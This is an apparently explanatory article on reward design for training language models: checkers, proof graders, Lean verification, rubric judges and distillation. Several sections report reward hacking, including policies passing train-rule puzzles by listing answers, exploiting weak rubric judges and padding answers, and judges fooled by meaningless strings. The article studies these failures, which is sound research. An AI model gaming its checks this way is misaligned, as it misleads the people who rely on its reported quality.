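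Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, but HERO also relies most on the reward model for rejected answers. When the checker rejects every answer in a group, only the reward model distinguishes them. GRPO as DeepSeek defines it would then divide by the tiny standard deviation of the scores, making small differences count as much as large ones. A policy that trained for much longer might learn to exploit those differences.

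### Policies exploit checkers too

A checkable reward is safe only if the program checks what the developer wants. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find the rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") without finding any rule.

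To detect this shortcut, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name and tested the answer again. An answer that only lists names fails after the renaming, while a real rule still works. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with a stricter checker that includes the renaming test. With the usual checker, the reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

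Some released models also use the shortcut. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained these models, so the training experiment is better evidence of what causes the shortcut. That experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one small model, but it shows that a policy can hack a reward that has no learned component.

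Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger the errors. If a checker accepts a fraction p of wrong answers and rejects a fraction q of correct ones, both at random, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − p − q. With both at 10%, the signal is 80% as strong, and training is mostly slower. But in one experiment they review, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

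A shortcut that works on many questions is especially likely to spread. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the checker penalised that answer on the other 63 problems. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

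This may explain why listing the trains became common in Helff and colleagues' model, since the trick works on every puzzle. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment in which incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the reward but did not reduce accuracy on new problems.

These findings weaken DeepSeek's first reason for avoiding learned rewards, because policies hack checkers too. The second reason, that learned rewards are harder to repair, holds up better. Helff and colleagues closed their loophole by renaming the trains, and Gupta and Joshi report an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60. A language-model judge is harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi also review an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge to reject the meaningless strings that had fooled it, which cut its mistaken approvals during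 training by more than 90%. Another search then found new strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

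## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained proof grader as the reward

DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of R1's training, but in November 2025 it returned to them with a learned reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs and then trained a prover, the policy here, using the grades as its reward.

Checking final answers would not have been enough, because wrong reasoning can produce a right answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected various models' responses to 2,500 problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and human annotators found that 17% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that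 also required a sound derivation, as judged by a language model. It scored 7 to 9 points higher on three tests of competition mathematics than the same model rewarded for right answers alone.

Many theorem-proving problems also have no final answer. A request to prove that there are infinitely many primes already states the conclusion, so a grader can judge only the argument.

### Training the grader

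DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website about competition mathematics. One of its existing models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

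The grader is a generative reward model. It reads a problem and a proof, with no reference solution, writes an analysis of any faults, and gives one of the three scores. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = format × (1 − |grader's score − expert's score|)

The format term is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0.5 and the grader gives it 1, the reward is 0.5.

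This formula checks the score but not the analysis. When an expert has given a proof 0, the grader earns the full reward for giving 0, even if the faults it lists do not exist. Invented faults would make the analysis useless to anyone trying to repair the proof.

To close this loophole, DeepSeek trained a second grader, called a meta-verifier, to grade the first one's analyses. Experts rated a set of analyses on whether the faults they listed were real and justified the first grader's score, and the second grader learned to predict these ratings. DeepSeek then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so a correct score with invented faults could receive no reward.

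On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader both rewarded the analyses and measured their quality, so these figures are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

Other graders have the same weakness. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to judge 888 proofs that experts had already marked. The average share of invalid proofs that the models correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the model also gave sound reasons for it.

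### Rewarding the proof and the self-assessment

DeepSeek could have trained the prover on the grader's scores alone. But when it asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in one response, the prover tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found faults. DeepSeek therefore required a self-assessment after each proof, in the same form as the grader's analysis, and rewarded both parts:

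reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score is (1 − |prover's own score − grader's score|) multiplied by a rating of the written self-assessment. By this stage one model had learned both grading tasks, so it gave both this rating and the proof score.

Suppose the prover omits a case and the grader gives the proof 0.5. If the prover rates its proof 1 and the grader gives the written self-assessment 0 for not mentioning the omission, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5, or 0.38. If the prover describes the omission accurately and rates the proof 0.5, it earns the other 0.24, for a total of 0.62. If it adds the missing case and correctly rates the proof 1, it earns 1.00.

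The reward gives more weight to the proof than to the self-assessment. A hopeless proof with a perfect self-assessment earns only 0.24, so a prover cannot earn a high reward by writing bad proofs and describing their faults.

R1 trained on preference rewards for only 400 steps, but here a learned score was the main reward throughout the prover's reinforcement learning.

### How repeated grading replaced human labels

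As a prover improves, its errors become subtler and experts take longer to find them. The Atari experiments had the same need for new labels as the policy changed, and people supplied them. Shao and colleagues automated the work by having the grader analyse each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, they ran several second-grader assessments of it and kept the analysis if a majority confirmed it. The label then followed from three rules:

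- If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score that the proof had received, that score became the label.
- If no analysis found a confirmed fault, the label was 1.
- In all other cases, DeepSeek discarded the proof or sent it to an expert.

The procedure relies on the observations that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and that more attempts make finding it more likely. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely, and DeepSeek found in its checks that these labels agreed well with expert judgments.

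In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced human work in a different way. They kept a proof only if five judgments from three models agreed on whether it was correct. People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model. This took less than 100 hours, while labelling the roughly 20,000 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200. In the combinations that passed, the models' labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. Training on the data raised a 32-billion-parameter grader's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4%.

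### Results and who judged them

DeepSeek used its own grader for some of its tests and human experts for others:

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, no revision | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's own grader |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematical experts |
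| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points | Mathematical experts |

The best human score on Putnam 2024 was 90. The first row is the weakest evidence because DeepSeek had trained the prover to satisfy earlier versions of the same grader. The expert-judged results do not have this problem, but all three contests took place before DeepSeek released the model.

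The contest results also depended on a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised each of the 64 best proofs eight times, using one analysis for each revision. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. The same model wrote and graded the proofs, so the training had produced a useful grader as well as a prover.

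*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeekMath-V2's training as expensive, hard to reproduce and dependent on human judgments at several stages. The paper's own prover has 4 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeekMath-V2's 685 billion. It first imitated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then trained on scores from a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model that followed a separate marking scheme for each problem. The prover scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% with a much longer search. The GPT-OSS model was prompted to grade proofs, not trained to, so this is borderline evidence for reward learning. It does suggest that later developers can avoid much of the original expense, partly by training on the original model's proofs.

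### How far the grader and prover share blind spots

In each round, DeepSeek trained the grader first and then started the prover from the grader's weights. From the second round on, the grader itself started from a model that could both grade and write proofs. If that model can't detect a certain kind of error, the prover may make the error and the grader may miss it.

The reward for self-assessment does not help when the grader misses an error. Suppose the grader gives a score of 1 to a fatally flawed proof. A prover that also rates the proof 1 can earn the full reward of 1.00, while one that correctly rates it 0 earns only 0.76. The formula rewards agreement with the grader, so it rewards honesty only when the grader is right. Repeated grading does not help either if all 64 analyses overlook the same error.

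*QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports that a model checking its own proofs in a separate call often missed subtle flaws because it had the same reasoning tendencies as when it wrote them. QED's developers prompted these models but didn't train them as graders, so the finding may apply less strongly to DeepSeek's models.

Using different models does not remove the risk. In Yang and colleagues' study, three models from three companies agreed unanimously, yet 12 of the 30 combinations the researchers checked failed the human audit.

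DeepSeek's contest results are evidence that the problem was limited on olympiad-style mathematics. Experts confirmed the solutions that had passed all 64 analyses, and the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs when it did not fully solve a problem. But the three contests have only 24 problems in total, and most of the training problems came from similar contests.

Graders have more trouble with advanced mathematics. Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 proofs for university-level problems, and chose the proofs partly because they were hard to judge. The best model rejected only 55.8% of the invalid proofs for sound reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones, even when rejections counted regardless of the reasons given. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested graders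 on 21 proofs. Three standard methods repeatedly accepted some invalid proofs and reported non-existent gaps in valid ones. A stricter method that checked each step rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones.

Training a grader for the task helps considerably. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to grade proofs, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. A second grading model could compare each analysis of a proof with an expert's, so it did not have to determine independently whether a fault was real. The final system accepted a proof only if it passed all eight separate analyses. On held-out proofs, its verdicts had an F1 score of 82.1, well above that of GPT-5.5. F1 accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs.

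### Formal proof as the reward

A developer can avoid a learned grader by having the prover write in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks every logical step, and using the result of that check as the reward. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a search algorithm. The network proposes proof steps and estimates how many remain, and the algorithm explores the most promising steps. Each step lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher. The network first trained on code and mathematical text and then learned to imitate human-written Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, it also learned from its own proofs and disproofs, but only those that Lean had accepted.

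The main difficulty was finding enough problems, because people had written very few in Lean. Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. The model turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements by translating each one many times. This took about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's TPU chips, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning.

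The final translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of IMO problems on its first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. They matter much more when someone wants the answer to a particular question. Experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five it attempted, after two to three days of further training on each, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

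A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) scored 35 points with a Gemini model that read and wrote natural language and finished within the contest's 4.5 hours. The IMO's graders marked the proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the same number of problems on the same exam without Lean. At that point, natural-language systems were faster and needed no translation.

### Lean as a source of feedback

In 2026, much of the progress with Lean came from using it while a model worked on a problem. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connected general models to Lean in a simple loop. The model edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 undergraduate competition problems in PutnamBench this way. AlphaProof had solved 56% of a held-out part of PutnamBench, using an average of 500 TPU-days per problem. The much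 cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of the 672 at about $1.08 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO.

General models have also overtaken more specialised systems on some open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini with AlphaProof. It solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general models at a similar cost. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus.

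These results show how useful Lean is as a checker, but not what rewards the general models trained on. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude. Lean accepted the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean code, but that is no evidence that Anthropic trained Claude with Lean as the reward.

The proof does illustrate an advantage of formal checkers over learned graders. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core checker in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

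Even a perfect checker can verify only the formal statement it is given. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which had already been proved, because the formal version was missing a hypothesis. For the Riemann hypothesis, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools checked that the formal statement matched the one in Lean's standard library, and that other programs then checked the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues guarded against mistranslation by requiring their system to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first few terms of its sequence.

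Translating existing research into Lean also remains laborious. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers, which required proofs of 258 lemmas and theorems. Aristotle, a commercial Lean system, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

Lean is now the stronger option when a problem has a reliable formal statement and the developer needs certainty. A trained grader can reward work on problems that nobody has translated into Lean and give partial credit, but it may accept wrong proofs. No direct comparison shows which is the better training reward, because DeepSeekMath-V2 and AlphaProof also differ in size, starting model and search method.

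Developers also combine Lean with model graders. Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, so AlphaProof Nexus uses a smaller Gemini model to rank unfinished proofs and choose which to pursue. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to help train a grader for proofs in ordinary language. The grader labels each step as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole proof. For a flawed proof, the reward for the labels is the share of correct steps it identifies multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it identifies. If it finds the one bad step in a five-step proof but also rejects one of the four good steps, this part of the reward is 0.75. If it rejects every step, this part is 0, so it cannot score well by rejecting everything.

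## DeepSeek-V4 and rubric grading: the model as its own reward model

A proof grader can apply one standard to every problem, because a proof should always be complete and correct. But for medical advice, business writing and research summaries, what makes a good answer changes from one prompt to the next. A rubric can state the requirements for each prompt, and a language model can then grade answers against it. In 2026 DeepSeek adopted this approach to train DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that a program cannot easily check, and the model graded its own answers.

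### Scoring an answer against a rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used language models to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science prompts. One prompt describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). But correcting the acidity too quickly is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq.

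Suppose a model explains all this correctly and then recommends 500 mEq. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for each category of criterion, a judge would mark the answer as follows:

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose should be only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
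| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

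The reward here is 4.0/5.3, or 0.75. With the right dose, it would be 0.94. Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. A checkable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks.

An answer with the wrong dose should arguably not receive three quarters of the maximum reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. A program also checks individual criteria where it can. A language model extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a position in an image, without seeing the correct value, and the program compares it with the correct one. On tasks that combine images and text, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks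 than one rewarded only for correct final answers.

### What rubrics add during training

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10 worked better than the weighted sum. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, this method raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was 7%.

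GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned that judge's preferences. The smaller GPQA gain is more trustworthy because the questions have known answers. Gunjal and colleagues prompted the judge rather than training it, so this is borderline evidence for reward learning.

A separate experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench and 1,000 others for testing, shows where the gains came from:

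| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer was barely better than a rating by a judge that saw the reference answer. The rubrics therefore still depended on expert knowledge, but one good answer per prompt was enough to supply it.

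In the Atari experiments, people had to keep comparing new clips as the policy changed, whereas a developer can apply a rubric to any number of new answers without more human work. The rubric does have to fit the prompt, since using the same general criteria for every prompt did worse in the main experiments. The exact weights seem to matter less. Training with rubrics that had no importance categories scored 38.8%, slightly above the 37.2% for complete rubrics.

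### How DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards when training R1 to reason, but used a reward model trained on comparisons for helpfulness. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports on the training of two later models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Fixed rules and test cases still provide the rewards for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. It prepares training data with rubrics, and a generative reward model grades the policy's attempts against them.

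The policy itself is that reward model, so the same network writes answers and assesses them, and reinforcement learning improves both skills. Because DeepSeek trains the network to judge, this is reward learning in the full sense, whereas Gunjal and colleagues used an off-the-shelf judge.

DeepSeek argues that a model that reasons well will also judge well, and that this makes the scores highly robust. It also says the model needs only a minimal set of varied human annotations, because it can use its own reasoning to generalise from them. Using the same model as the judge also saves DeepSeek from building a second very large one, but each assessment still takes computation because the model has to write it out.

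DeepSeek gives few measurements to support these claims. In describing the method, it does not say how many annotations it used or what reward trained the model's judging. It does not compare the method with a scalar reward model or a separate judge, or report how often the model's grades match people's. The finished model's benchmark scores don't show how much self-grading contributed, because DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the pretraining data and the final training stage. V4 is still good evidence that the method is practical at the largest scale. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning was only three to six months behind the best closed models.

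Yu and colleagues give a fuller account of how to train a rubric judge, although their judge is separate from the policy. They had several leading models grade sample answers and used the median grade for each criterion as the label. They then rewarded the judge for formatting its assessment correctly and for matching the labels. In a held-out test, it reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria. People did not have to grade the answers, but the judge may have learned errors that the leading models share.

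Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had already used self-grading for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025. On open-ended prompts, K2 compared its own answers in pairs, using rubrics that expressed general values, rubrics that targeted known forms of reward hacking, and rubrics that people had written for particular situations. K2 first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating K2's judging with answers to tasks where a program can check which answers are right. This provides an outside check on the judge, but it assumes that skill at judging mathematics and code carries over to judging prose. Moonshot also trained a separate reward model to detect factual claims that the context doesn't support. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the company later extended its reinforcement learning to text and images together.

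Experiments with smaller models give conflicting evidence on self-grading. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that replacing a separate reward model with the policy cut training costs and improved performance on hard tasks, but its experiments cover only HealthBench. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model graded its own answers during training, and its score on HealthBench's hard tasks fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Two smaller Qwen3 models trained with the same judge also scored lower, so self-grading may not have been the cause. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the failure.

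A stronger model should judge its own work better, but like DeepSeek's proof grader, it can't penalise an error it doesn't detect.

### Merging specialists by on-policy distillation

A general-purpose model has to learn from many rewards, and training on one can damage skills that depend on another. DeepSeek used to handle this with a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4 it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match teacher models on text the student writes.

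DeepSeek first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each learns from examples in its own area and then goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. More than ten of these specialists become the teachers of a single student, which learns by minimising

loss = w₁ × KL(π ‖ E₁) + w₂ × KL(π ‖ E₂) + … + w_N × KL(π ‖ E_N)

Here π is the student, E₁ to E_N are the specialists, and each w is one specialist's weight. In practice the student learns from the specialist that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for mathematics problems. Because the student writes the text, the teacher can correct the mistakes the student actually makes. Online DPO had the same advantage over offline DPO because it trained on fresh answers.

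For a single token, the KL divergence is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

student's probability × ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student gets this kind of guidance at every token, whereas a reward is usually one number for a whole answer.

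Earlier work often saved computation by using only the token the student wrote, and treating ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) as that token's advantage. In the example, the first token would give 0.59 and the second −1.61. The average is −0.51, the negative of the true divergence, but any single estimate is far off. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing that many probabilities for every position and teacher would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

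DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the losses that often result from mixed reinforcement learning or from averaging the specialists' weights. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Wu et al., 2026) independently compares all three methods using the same specialists, and its results suggest that the overall difference is small. Average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, although scores on single benchmarks differed by as much as 8.6.

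Distillation has nevertheless spread. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) keeps the same sequence of imitation, reinforcement learning and distillation, and reports that all substantive changes in this part of training were to the data. Nvidia also combines reinforcement learning with distillation from several teachers in its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, as *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes.

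On-policy distillation does not remove the need for rewards. Once a student matches its teacher exactly, the divergence between them is zero and the student has nothing more to learn, so any ability beyond imitation has to come from the teacher's own training. V4's teachers are specialist models that acquired their abilities through reinforcement learning, with rewards from programs or from the generative reward model. If a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the student will copy that behavior.

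Training specialists separately may still make learned rewards easier to use. R1's programming scores fell while it trained on a helpfulness reward model. Such a decline should matter less when the final model learns programming from a different teacher. Developers can also retrain one faulty specialist without repeating the others' reinforcement learning, although they must then repeat the distillation.

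### How good the judge has to be

Using a leading model to grade every answer in a training run is expensive. Two experiments from 2026 tested the effect of using a cheaper judge, and their results seem at first to conflict. Both used prompted judges, so they are only indirect evidence about trained ones.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results but never supplied rewards. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each.

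With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

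The judges made similar mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming the bicarbonate formula without applying it. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different claim.

Plesner and colleagues compared many more judges. They screened 52 models and chose 12 as judges for training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, financial and legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models. The table shows some results for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench's hard tasks. F1 measures how well each judge's verdicts agreed with those of the three reference models.

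| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

The judge with the lowest agreement produced a poor result, but otherwise agreement only weakly predicted the final score. One likely reason is that GRPO compares answers only with others to the same prompt, so a judge that scores them all too high by the same amount does no harm.

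Gemma 4 26B did well as a judge in all three subjects. On average, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it scored one point out of 100 below the best result from any judge and achieved 95% of the largest improvement from any judge. Judging a thousand answers costs about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, so judging the roughly 96,000 answers in a HealthBench run costs about $43 with Gemma instead of $12,800 with Opus. That $43 would buy at most 43 human comparisons, at a dollar or more each.

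Training was not always robust, especially for smaller models. On a mixture of ordinary and hard HealthBench tasks, training with four of the eight judges tested lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score. The 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with LFM2 24B ended up giving answers about one token long.

The two experiments mostly measured different things:

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Plesner and colleagues |
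|---|---|---|
| Training judges | 2 | 12 |
| Main question | Does the policy increasingly exploit the judge's errors? | Which judge produces the best final score? |
| Length of medical training | At least 450 steps | About 100 steps |

The two studies' results are compatible where they overlap. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. The best scores differed by 2.3 points, similar to the average gaps of one to three points that Plesner and colleagues report for their low-cost choices. Plesner and colleagues stopped after about 100 steps, so their runs may have ended before a similar decline could begin, although steps in the two studies may differ in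 size. They also state that they did not run a dedicated test for reward hacking.

So a cheap judge seems adequate for a short run, provided it isn't among the weakest. For a long run, a developer needs a better judge or a reliable way to tell when to stop. The training reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's scores did. A developer could stop training when the measure stops improving.

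### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge cannot correct a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

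The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% required a check for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with a different balance. The panel consisted entirely of language models, so people might have judged the longer answers differently.

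The same problem could be hidden in Plesner and colleagues' results, because their reference judges also graded answers against rubrics. On the financial and legal tasks, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. The longer answers may have been more useful, or the models may have learned to write more because longer answers satisfy more criteria.

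Adding criteria against padding and error could help, but judges may not apply them reliably. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations with known labels. The model recognised 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. It also tended to be lenient. In a separate test on research reports, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria, only moderately more than expected by chance.

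Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine the rubric with a separate judgment of the whole answer. If a prompt contains exact requirements, such as a word limit, a program checks those as well. The reward is then

reward = (rubric score + program score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets the influence of the overall score. Suppose an answer meets every criterion in the rubric (1), exceeds the word limit, which is the only exact requirement (0), and reads poorly as a whole (0.4). If α is 1, the reward is 0.47, compared with 1 under the rubric alone.

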